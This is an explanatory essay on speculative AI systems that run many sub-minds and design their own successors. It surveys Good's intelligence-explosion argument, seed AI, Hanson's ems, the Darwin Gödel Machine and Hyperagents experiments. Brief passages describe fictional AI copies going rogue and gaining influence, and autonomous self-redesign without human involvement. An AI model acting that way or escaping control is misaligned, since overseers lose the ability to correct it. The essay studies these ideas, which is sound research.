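# Future AI minds that contain sub-minds and redesign their own successors

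## What is the idea, and where did it come from?

A future AI system might run many minds inside itself and use them to design its next version, and each later version could do the same. This speculation combines an old theory about what minds are made of with an old argument about machines that design machines. Nobody had built such a system by late 2026, though AI companies had built pieces of one.

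Richard Ngo's short story "One" sets out the whole idea in a few pages. Ngo is an AI researcher and philosopher who, according to the podcast Manifold, used to work on the governance team at OpenAI. The *Fiction* index on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, dates the story to October 2023. The narrator is an AI system that works in homes, factories and offices across the world. It consists of a billion copies of one trained model, some of which have since specialised. The copies often act alone, but information about their work flows to a central hub, where other copies judge how well each job went and how to adjust the model. Whenever several copies finish a task together, the system uses their output to train a single copy to produce the same result directly. Each copy can then do what used to take a team, teams of the improved copies do better work still, and the cycle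 repeats. The narrator expects that one copy will soon match ten of the present ones, then a hundred, then a thousand.

Ngo also wrote some failures into the cycle. Training once gave too much weight to copies with eventful histories, so the system drifted towards taking risks, although no copy wanted that. Occasionally a copy goes rogue and gains influence until the others catch it. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that the cycle would work, but it includes all the parts of the idea and combines two assumptions that are worth considering separately.

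### Many minds, and redesign

The idea combines two assumptions. The first is that an AI system, the *host system*, contains other minds, called *sub-minds*. A sub-mind is a process that reasons and acts towards a goal. It may be a copy of the main model or a specialist for one task, and the host system starts, directs and ends it. The second is that the host system builds a *successor*, a next version meant to replace it, and the successor builds another.

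Many minds can exist without any redesign. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to find a fault in a large program. The assistant starts twenty copies of itself, gives each a different folder to read and collects their reports. Once the fault turns up the copies end, and the assistant that answers the next morning is the same one that answered today. The economist Robin Hanson worked out a case on a much larger scale. As the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes it, Hanson imagined an economy that can turn computers into skilled workers by running emulations of human brains, and concluded that it would double in size every few months. That is startling growth, and it comes from copying alone. Hanson's model has nobody in it who is smarter than a human being, and nobody who invents such a mind. (His copies also make up an economy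 rather than one system.)

An AI could also redesign itself without containing sub-minds. For example, a single program could read its own source code, find a better way of doing something, write the change in and restart, with only one process ever doing any thinking.

The assumptions are connected, because redesign takes labour and sub-minds could supply it. But AI systems working well in teams is no evidence that they can build better successors, and a system's ability to improve its successor is no reason to expect that it contains sub-minds.

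### Models, weights and versions

In today's AI, a *model* is a very large mathematical function. A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece. A computer picks one, adds it to the end and runs the function again. What the function computes depends on its *weights*, a list of numbers, billions or more in large models. In *training*, a program sets the weights. It runs the model on an example, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Later stages of training use scored tasks instead of examples to imitate. *Inference* means running the model after training, with the weights fixed. Training and inference both use computing power, or *compute*.

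Training is the expensive part of making a mind of this kind, and it produces a file. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run a thousand copies and pay only for inference, so a billion copies is less far-fetched for software than for people.

An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools. Software around the model treats some of its output as commands, such as to open a file or start a test. The software carries out these commands and feeds the results back as new input until the task is finished or the budget runs out. A thousand agents can run on the same weights and differ only in their instructions and in what each has read so far. The sub-minds in the coding example are agents.

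A working AI system has weights, code around the weights, and instructions, and "a new version" could mean a change to any of them. The instructions are text that the model reads before it begins a task. Rewriting them takes minutes and doesn't change the model, though the system may then use the model's abilities much better. The code determines which tools the system has, what it stores between tasks, and when it starts a sub-mind. Changing the weights means training the model further, or designing a new network and training it from scratch, which for the largest models takes months and a great many chips. Any of these changes produces a successor, but people who expect a large leap in ability usually mean new weights.

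An AI's successor could be a separate system or a changed version of the same one. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls the first kind of self-improvement "easy" and the second "hard". In the easy kind, AI researchers replace the human ones at a company and develop other, better AI systems. In the hard kind, an AI alters its own structure, beyond the values of its weights, and keeps the same memories and goals but runs more efficiently. The post's example, admittedly unrealistic, is a language model that replaces one type of component in its own network without wrecking itself. The easy kind is much closer to how companies already work, but it doesn't guarantee that the new system will share its builder's goals, because the builder has made a different system.

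### Good's argument of 1965

The wish for software that improves itself is as old as computer science, as Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out. The classic argument that such a process would run away comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking and on early computer designs. It takes up one paragraph of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and it goes like this:

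1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Therefore there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
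5. Therefore the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Later writers, including Yudkowsky, have often repeated the paragraph without that proviso. Vernor Vinge quoted it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that made "the Singularity" a common name for the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

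Good's claim that such a machine "could design even better machines" is fairly safe. If people designed the first one, and it is far better than people at design, it ought to be able to improve on their work. The next step, from better machines to an explosion, is disputed. Good's only support for it in the paragraph is the word "unquestionably", and, as Yudkowsky remarks, many people have questioned it since.

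An explosion requires more than Good's third step, in which each machine designs a better one. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is better by one unit on some scale, that successor designs one better by half a unit, the next by a quarter, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, forever, but the total gain never reaches two units. For an explosion, the gains have to hold up from one generation to the next, and the generations must not take longer and longer to produce.

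In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers called the premise that would fill the first part of this gap the *proportionality thesis*. In the version that Yudkowsky quotes, an increase of δ in the intelligence of a system (within a certain class of systems) yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The thesis rules out the shrinking series above, but it doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Yudkowsky recast the dispute as one about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking power a system gets back for the thinking it puts into improving itself. Economists have since built growth models to try to quantify that return.

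All of this supports only the idea of redesign. Good's argument has no premise about how many minds the machine contains, and it would work with just one. Most of the same paper is about his theory of the parts of a mind, but those parts are not themselves minds. In the abstract, he proposed to explain the brain through "subassemblies", which are pieces of brain activity. This modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that thought depends on assemblies of brain cells. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

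### Seed AI and the society of mind

Good's machine starts out far above human ability. Yudkowsky asked whether self-improvement could start from a much lower level. In a mailing-list message of November 1999, he was already defending his claim to have invented the term "seed AI", which he defined in the same exchange as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it (Yudkowsky, 1999). He devoted a section of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a long treatment of how to make such a system benevolent, to the idea. According to LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry, the program would probably have minimal intelligence at first, and would reach human level or beyond over many rounds of rewriting, with no human intervention.

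Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) gives the reasoning behind this. Evolution has no foresight, so it had to accumulate a lot of specialised machinery before it happened to produce general intelligence. Human designers can plan, so they could build a primitive but complete mind from the start. Once that mind has any intelligence, its intelligence becomes a tool for building the rest. Yudkowsky was more cautious about timing than the word "seed" suggests. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expected "true recursive self-improvement" only after the AI had reached significant general intelligence. That passage is the earliest use of the phrase in Cunningham's chronology.

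Seed AI is the purest example of an AI that redesigns itself without containing sub-minds, but part of the idea is dated. Yudkowsky pictured an AI reading and rewriting its source code. Most of a present-day model's abilities lie in its weights, which nobody can read like a program, so a system trying to build a better successor has to propose a change, train a model, and test it, as human researchers do.

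The idea that a mind could contain sub-minds has a separate origin. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a human mind is a huge collection of small processes, none of them intelligent. He called these processes agents, years before the word took on its present meaning. His running example is a child stacking blocks. An agent called Builder makes a tower only by switching other agents on and off. One of these, Add, puts another block on the pile, relying on Find, Get and Put. None of these agents understands what a tower is, and the skill comes from how they are arranged. Agents can also conflict, as when Builder and Wrecker, which knocks towers down, compete for control of the child's hands.

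Minsky is only a partial source for the idea of a mind that contains other minds. He made it respectable to think of one mind as an organisation, with management and internal conflict. But his agents are too simple to think, whereas each sub-mind in Ngo's story could do a job by itself, and his theory doesn't require the parts of a mind to be minds. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper is similarly limited as a source. It describes intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialised, interdependent subsystems and compares them to bodily organs, since a human without a heart stops functioning rather than becoming slightly less efficient. A host system with a billion copies of a sub-mind, by contrast, could lose one and hardly change. The case for filling a mind with complete, interchangeable minds therefore has to come from somewhere else.

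### What "recursive self-improvement" refers to

By 2026 people were using the phrase "recursive self-improvement" well beyond seed AI, and with very different meanings. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by researchers at an organisation that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes these meanings. All of them involve some feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Some people, including Elon Musk and the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, apply the phrase to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for full autonomy, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people.

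A company whose model writes most of its code under human supervision easily meets the broadest of these definitions, but not the one that requires full autonomy. In *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times from September 2026, the computer scientist John Thickstun said that a kind of recursive self-improvement had been going on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, instead described the autonomous kind in the same article, and thought it was perhaps the worst idea in human history. Even one writer can need both senses. Cunningham quotes Clark, in 2026, distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies starts to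 compound.

Ajeya Cotra's milestones, which Cunningham also lists, replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. A field reaches *adequacy* when AI systems can just barely keep it going without people. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI systems would slow it more than removing all the people would, and *supremacy* when removing the people would speed it up. This scale probably describes AI research better than any single threshold, though it measures who is doing the work rather than how fast the work goes.

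METR's researchers chose not to use the phrase as a technical term. From here on, *recursive self-improvement* means a process in which an AI system helps to build a better successor, which helps to build the next. This is close to the programmer Simon Willison's (2026) gloss, "when AI systems help train their successors". People may still take part, and the process may be slow. *Self-sustaining acceleration*, the property METR's researchers focus on, is progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. An *intelligence explosion* is a very rapid, self-driven rise in capability. Some economists define explosions more strictly. In a 2019 paper that Cunningham quotes, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish growth whose rate rises without bound, while output stays finite at every date, from growth in which output becomes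 infinite in finite time.

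## Why might one intelligence be made of many minds?

The reasons for building one mind out of complete minds come mostly from computing. A company can copy a trained model, run the copies at the same time in different places, and let them exchange what they find, which nobody can do with a brain.

### What more minds can add

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) described three ways for a mind to exceed a human one, which Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 5* (2014) summarises. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do tasks that other animals cannot. Corporations are the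 closest thing today to a collective superintelligence, as AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* points out, but Bostrom reserved the term for systems far more powerful than any existing human group.

The advantage of sub-minds is collective. Adding copies doesn't make any one copy think faster, and it doesn't obviously let the group grasp an idea that no copy could grasp alone.

Grace suggested that, in theory, a comparably fast single mind could do anything a collective could, at least as well. Her example was finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once finish only a bit sooner than one. A group also has to divide the work and spend resources on communication. Groups combine different knowledge and approaches, but Grace noted that one fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

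But running more copies of a model is easier than making one copy faster. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, so extra chips speed up a single line of thought only up to a point, while starting a second line just takes more chips. Copies are the obvious way to use those chips when the work divides easily, as with the twenty folders of code in the earlier example, but they help much less when each step depends on the last, as in a long calculation.

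Bostrom also thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. For example, a large enough collective of researchers might design a mind of higher quality, though that would count as redesigning a successor.

### Copying, sharing and distance

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, lists several advantages of digital minds over biological ones that grow as computers improve. One is that a computer can copy a system's memories along with its code. An AI that has spent a month learning a company's accounts could become a hundred such AIs in an afternoon, and the other ninety-nine would need no training. Ngo argues in *AGIs as collectives* (2020) that even a developer that sets out to build only one AI has a strong incentive to copy it. More copies do more work, and if the work produces new knowledge,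 it is useful to let the copies communicate.

The number of AI instances could become very large. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. This gives 11.25, which they round down to 10. After ten years of tenfold growth, it would be possible to run ten billion AI instances for every one that can be run today, which is more than the number of people alive. They present this as a hypothetical, since the trends may slow and larger models may use up much of the gain.

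Copies can also learn from each other in ways that people can't. They can store and replay one another's inputs and outputs, and copies with the same weights can share changes to those weights. If a thousand identical copies train on different experiences, a program can average their weight changes and apply the result to all of them. Genewein and colleagues describe this only for fairly uniform copies. Copies that have specialised, by changing their weights in different directions, would be harder to combine, so sub-minds that differ in useful ways may be less able to pool what they learn.

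Fast exchange makes central control more workable too. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can talk to only so many people, whereas an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. But limited communication may also be useful. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little. Machines with fast input and output may not need such abstractions, so they may not develop them.

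Distance, by contrast, forces decisions away from the centre. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, calculates that minds running at a thousand times human speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel that distance and back, which such a mind would experience as a tenth of a second, about the length of a human reaction. A question sent to Neptune and its answer take more than eight hours, which the same mind would experience as nearly a year. A system spread that widely would need something at the far end that can decide for itself. It could still be one system, just as empires in the age of sail remained single states despite communication delays of months.

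### Spurs and the automated firm

*The Age of Em* also gives the most detailed example of short-lived copies. Hanson's brain emulations, or *ems*, routinely make *spurs*, copies that start when the working day begins and end or retire by its close. Spurs do most of the work in this economy, and many of their tasks take about an hour of subjective time. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, presumably because nobody has to pay for their sleep and leisure, but the original em loses the chance to learn from the task.

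Ending the copy can protect privacy. A police spur could read someone's private records, report any crimes it found and then end, erasing its memory of everything else it read. Hanson expects ems to regard such an ending as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as a death.

An em with its spurs is a small host system, though the wider em economy isn't. This system involves almost no redesign, because Hanson assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks.

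In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagined a firm in which every worker and manager is an AI. Copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers, review every change to its code and answer every customer. A central AI, "mega-Sundar", constantly starts specialised copies and reabsorbs what they have learned. It could do this through summaries, by passing internal representations directly between models, or by editing weights to add a particular insight. Since ordinary workers would cost little more than the compute they run on, the firm could afford to spend heavily on mega-Sundar, and Patel thought $100 billion a year might be money well spent.

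Mega-Sundar closely fits the definition of a host system. It also redesigns itself gradually, because each round of reabsorbing its copies changes the centre, and therefore the next copies.

Patel gave himself only a 25% chance of having roughly described how such firms will work. Reabsorption is probably the weakest step. Copying a model is routine, but combining what thousands of specialised copies have learned, without losing any of it, is much harder, and Patel mostly assumes that future systems will manage it. He expects "approximately no miscommunication" between the copies, but in a footnote he considers keeping their communication in discrete symbols, because having to compress a thought can turn it into an insight.

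Patel also doubted that one such firm would inevitably take over the whole economy. Firms grow when doing something in-house is cheaper than buying it, and copying makes many things cheaper to do in-house. But a firm needs an external measure of whether its plans are good, and the market provides one through profit and loss. Planning inside a very large firm could diverge from that measure for a while before anyone noticed.

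### What could one mind not reproduce inside itself?

In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge sorted AI futures into "AI monotheism", where one AI improves itself until it far surpasses everything else, and "AI polytheism", where many AIs compete. In 2026 Millidge described what the inside of a dominant AI might look like, and called the description "wildly speculative".

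Millidge expects that minds could go through a transition like the one in which single cells joined to form bodies. Those cells became more specialised than any bacterium and lost the ability to live and reproduce alone. Similarly, a "supermind" would start huge numbers of specialised sub-minds that could do difficult work but couldn't own resources, set their own objectives or control their own updates. The supermind would hold those powers and would also have to stop sub-minds from pursuing goals of their own, as a body has to suppress cancer.

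Independent minds would keep an advantage over such a system only if their independence had benefits that one mind couldn't reproduce inside itself. Millidge calls these benefits the *internalization gap*. Suppose fifty independent laboratories make 100 useful discoveries a year, and a supermind that runs fifty laboratories internally makes 90. The gap is ten discoveries a year. If the gap were zero, everything would end up inside one mind under strong enough competition.

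A gap of zero follows from what Millidge calls *strategy stealing*, the assumption that a more intelligent agent can do everything a less intelligent one can, and more. Such an agent could fill every niche with its own specialists. Millidge saw several ways this could fail. Some strategies depend on who uses them. For example, people obey the president of the United States but would not obey someone else who issued the same orders. Independent minds may also explore in directions that a central mind would never choose. A supermind could try to reproduce this by letting some specialists follow their own principles for long periods before reabsorbing them, but it would still choose which specialists to start.

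Easy communication doesn't clearly favour the supermind either, because it makes a capability easier both to bring inside and to buy from somebody else. Millidge left open which effect would be stronger. He also suggested that a supermind might not need complete minds for most tasks. It could keep only the capability a task requires and store it as a module, as programmers keep useful functions in a library. In that case, components that hardly count as sub-minds would do much of the work inside the supermind.

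Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (March 2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the picture of a single ascending mind is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". In their view, earlier jumps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language let people build on knowledge that none of them could have reconstructed alone. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next jump to come from billions of people working in shifting combinations with hundreds of billions, and later trillions, of AI agents, so that intelligence grows "like a city".

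The historical argument is good evidence that groups of thinkers can achieve much more than individuals, but weaker evidence that the groups will remain collections of separate minds. Human societies consist of separate people partly because nobody could copy a person or merge two people's memories, and software removes both limits. Evans and colleagues already describe agents that start copies of themselves, give the copies subtasks and recombine the results, which makes such an agent a host system with sub-minds. Their main disagreement with Millidge is over who controls the many minds, and the answer probably depends on laws, ownership and competition at least as much as on the nature of intelligence.

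### Are the voices in a model's reasoning sub-minds?

Evans and colleagues also cite an experiment that Evans and Agüera y Arcas had both worked on. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. They gave the same problems to ordinary instruction-following models that were not trained to do this.

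Kim and colleagues used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four conversational behaviours in the resulting texts: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting perspectives in conflict, and reconciling them. After adjusting for the problem and the length of the text, question-and-answer sequences were about 35 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in the text of its ordinary counterpart. Shifts of perspective were 21 points more common and reconciliations 19 points. The differences for QwQ-32B were larger, at 46, 38 and 34 points.

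These counts show only that the reasoning reads like a conversation. To find out whether the conversational style helps, Kim and colleagues changed a model's internal activity while it was working. They used a smaller model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into thousands of separate features that people can try to interpret. One of these features is active on words such as "Oh!", where a speaker expresses surprise or realisation. They tested the model on Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

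Over 1,024 problems, strengthening the surprise feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening the feature also increased all four conversational behaviours, along with checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

A separate experiment trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown, rewarding correct answers and formatting but not conversation. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and its output included more questions addressed to itself and contradicted earlier statements more often. Kim and colleagues also prepared some models with example dialogues and others with monologues, using the same problems and correct answers. After 40 steps of later training, the Qwen models prepared with dialogue scored about 38%, against 28% for those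 prepared with monologue. For a Llama model of similar size, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and about 18%. Qwen without preparation eventually caught up with the version prepared with dialogue, so for that model the preparation mainly sped up learning.

The intervention is strong evidence that something about this style improves reasoning, but it is less clear that the benefit comes from having several perspectives. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature helped only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind, while strengthening the surprise feature added almost 28 points to the model's unaltered score. Expressing surprise may help largely by making the model stop and try something else, which a single reasoner can also do.

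The voices also aren't sub-minds in the sense defined earlier. One process writes the whole text, and each new word can depend on everything before it, whichever voice the word seems to belong to. The voices can't work at the same time, hold separate memories or continue after the others stop. A commenter on *AGIs as collectives* proposed a useful test for telling one AI from several, which is to cut every cable between two sets of computers and see whether both sides still pursue goals. The twenty copies in the coding example could pass if each ran on its own machine. The test can't separate the voices, because no cable runs between them. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion, but the answer matters little here. If the software started a separate agent for each voice, those agents would be sub-minds,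 but nobody did that in this experiment.

### One general model, many copies

A stronger objection to minds made of many minds is that, in the recent history of AI, general models have beaten collections of specialised ones. Millidge used to argue that specialisation would become more important, but conceded in 2026 that the last few years had "pretty convincingly falsified" this. Large single systems became more dominant as they became more intelligent. Part of the reason may be that training a whole network on one objective makes all its parts adapt to each other. Ngo drew a comparison with people, arguing that a human with a brain twice the size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans working together.

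The objection counts against a mind assembled from many different specialists. It is much weaker against a mind made of copies, because one general model can serve as manager, programmer and critic in a thousand simultaneous processes. In 2020, Ngo likewise distinguished a collective of generally intelligent AIs, which might start out identical, from a network of services that each do one kind of task. The success of general models arguably makes a collective of copies more likely, since every copy can take any role.

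One weakness of copies is that they are alike. Groups of people do well partly because their members know different things and make different mistakes. According to Genewein and colleagues, specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial, consisting of different instructions to the same general model, and the gains often come from doing things in parallel. They write that it is an open research question whether near-identical copies can achieve more together than parallel work alone would explain. Teams of agents have produced measurable gains on some tasks, but the same compute might have been better used on a larger model or a longer run of a single agent.

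One advantage of a collective is that its agents can change who reports to whom or how they settle disagreements, whereas the modules of a single trained network fit together rigidly. Ngo noted that the collective could make such changes itself. A host system could therefore produce a slightly different version of itself by reorganising its sub-minds, without changing any weights. But a group is harder to train than one mind, because it is difficult to tell which member deserves credit for a success. One agent's clumsy first attempts at a new skill can spoil the others' work, and the agent then learns from the lower reward to stop trying.

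### Would sub-minds be minds in their own right?

It isn't obvious how to count minds that share weights. Two conversations with the same model use identical weights but may have nothing else in common. Millidge treats them as two instances of one individual, as two printed copies of a book are instances of one text. Further training makes the instances diverge, so individuality becomes a matter of degree. The commenter who proposed the cable test also listed nine degrees of sameness between AIs. The list runs from AIs that are identical to the last bit to AIs with different designs. The degrees in between include, from most to least alike, AIs that share a remembered past, AIs with the same network but no shared memories, and AIs whose networks descend from a common ancestor in training.

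Millidge also asks what belongs to a sub-mind. Its abilities and task come from the host system. It may learn a few things of its own before the host reabsorbs it, but the host could rewrite those too. He uses the word *sovereignty* for the features of a mind that nothing outside it can alter at will. People have a good deal of sovereignty because rewriting a brain is nearly impossible. The sub-minds he describes would have none, and he concludes that such a system would contain only one fully autonomous individual.

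That conclusion is about control and leaves open whether sub-minds can be harmed. If a process can feel pain, the pain is no milder because another system could have removed it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom introduced the term *mind crime* for this kind of harm. His example is an AI that simulates human minds in great detail to learn about human psychology. If the simulations were conscious, the AI could make them suffer and then delete them, possibly in enormous numbers, without anyone outside seeing it. The essayist Brian Tomasik extended the concern to *suffering subroutines*, simpler processes within a larger computation that might have experiences that matter morally, even though nobody designed them as minds.

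Both concerns depend on whether such processes can be conscious, and there is no agreed test for that. A language model's statements about its feelings are poor evidence, since it learned to write from people who have feelings. It is also unclear how much harm ending a copy does. An AI whose exact state is stored can resume later, so stopping it may be more like sleep than death. When a spur ends, its original lives on with nearly all the same memories. Neither point would lessen any suffering a copy experiences while it is running.

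The disagreement about counting also matters here. If a host system runs the same painful hour a million times, identically, some people would say that a million minds have suffered, and others that one experience has occurred in a million places. The case for moral status is strongest for Hanson's spurs, because each one is an emulation of a whole human brain. It is much weaker for Millidge's stripped-down modules, which a supermind might prefer simply because they need less computing power.

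## How can a system redesign its own next version?

A successor can differ from the present version in its code, what it has learned, or how its members share the work. Genewein and colleagues sort self-improvement into three kinds along these lines and compare each with a way human abilities grew.

*Genetic* self-improvement changes code and designs, including network architectures, training algorithms and chips. These determine how capable a system could become with ideal data and enough compute. Humans can change at this level only through slow biological evolution, but an AI can edit its own code in minutes, so genetic changes could matter much more for AI than they have for people.

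*Memetic* self-improvement works through data, as culture does. One system uses compute to produce something reusable, such as a proof, a software tool or a worked solution. A later system reads it or trains on it, so it doesn't have to repeat the work.

*Cooperative* self-improvement, the only one of the three kinds that needs more than one mind, changes the division of labour. Specialists use fewer resources for the same work, the group uses what it saves to add members or specialise further, and the gains build up. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for food, even with every earlier scientific text at hand. They think it is unclear whether this kind of self-improvement will play a large part in AI.

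### Proof before change

The strictest way for a program to change its own code is to prove first that the change is worth making. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program in which one part works on tasks while another searches for proofs. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and its *utility*, the quantity it should maximise. From these it tries to prove that installing a certain rewrite of its code now will bring more expected utility than continuing to search for a better one. If it finds a proof, it installs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

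The statement the machine must prove is about expected utility, which counts everything that happens later, including later rewrites. It therefore accounts for the harm if a rewrite helps with today's task but makes the machine worse at finding later rewrites. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a single proof thus settles all the higher levels at once. The machine doesn't need to prove separately that it has improved its way of improving, its way of improving that, and so on.

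Such proofs are rarely available. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a tool for running tests. The effect of even this seemingly obvious improvement depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, and in some set-ups the tool may confuse the agent. To prove that the tool helps, the machine would need an exact theory of how a network with billions of weights responds to new text, and nobody has one. Better theorem-proving wouldn't help, because the machine would still lack true axioms to start from.

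Gödel's incompleteness theorems also imply a limit in principle. Any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, so the machine could miss helpful rewrites. In practice, this probably matters less than the missing theory.

Proofs exist for narrower claims, such as that a repaired component still meets its specification. Genewein and colleagues suggest that agents could use such proofs to patch their own critical parts safely, but these proofs don't show that the whole system has become more capable. The Gödel machine could in theory rewrite almost any part of itself, but nobody has made one work on practical problems.

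### Test the change and keep it

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. It begins with an archive that holds one simple coding agent. This agent runs on an existing language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring but giving every agent some chance.
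2. Have the parent study the logs of its own test results and propose one new feature for itself.
3. Have the parent write that feature into its own code. The edited version is the child.
4. Test the child on 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. Retest the most promising agents on a larger set.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Otherwise discard it.

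After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real Python software, up from 20% for the starting agent. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Later agents had practical new features, such as the ability to view selected lines instead of a whole file, or to attempt a task several times and have another model pick the best attempt.

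The archive was important. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent did worse than their own parents. In a variant that kept only the latest working version, one bad edit made all later progress harder.

In another variant, which is more informative about self-improvement, the original agent did all the editing, even after better agents existed. Scores rose early and then levelled off. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) calls recursion *structural* if a change made in one round controls how a later round works, and *effective* if the inherited change also leads to better successors, on a comparable budget and under independent tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine clearly has structural recursion, and the comparison with a fixed editor is decent evidence that the recursion was also effective, at least for coding.

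The gains also carried over to a different model and a different benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score.

Some of this improvement was catching up, however, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a very simple agent. The final agent roughly matched the best open-source agent designed by people, but fell short of the best commercial ones. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The system changed only the code around the model, while the model's weights, the benchmarks and the rules for managing the archive stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model, but left that out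 because of the computing cost.

A hand-written procedure for turning test results into instructions also stayed fixed. This did little harm in coding, because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself. But getting better at a task like writing poetry doesn't help an agent edit itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the edits into one program that can rewrite both.

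On coding, the self-editing program did about as well as the 2025 system. Its score for predicting which papers a conference had accepted rose from 0 to 0.71 on fresh papers, and its score for writing reward functions to train a simulated robot rose from 0.06 to 0.37. The 2025 system scored 0.59 and 0.35 on these two tasks after people adapted it to each by hand. The self-editing program needed no manual adaptation, and the differences between the two systems' scores weren't statistically significant.

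Zhang and colleagues then took editors that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them produce agents that grade answers to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 attempts, the original editor typically achieved no improvement, while the evolved editors achieved a substantial one. The evolved editors had developed methods that are useful in any field, such as keeping a memory between rounds and tracking which changes had worked. This is the most direct evidence in this line of work that a system got better at making improvements. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the starting agent scored zero by giving its answers in the wrong format, and an editor that had learned to check formats would have gained a lot from that alone.

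*Hyperagents* still used frozen models, fixed tasks and fixed tests, and Zhang and colleagues say it doesn't establish self-accelerating improvement. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) extends the approach to groups of agents that share their experience.

### AlphaEvolve and the training pipeline

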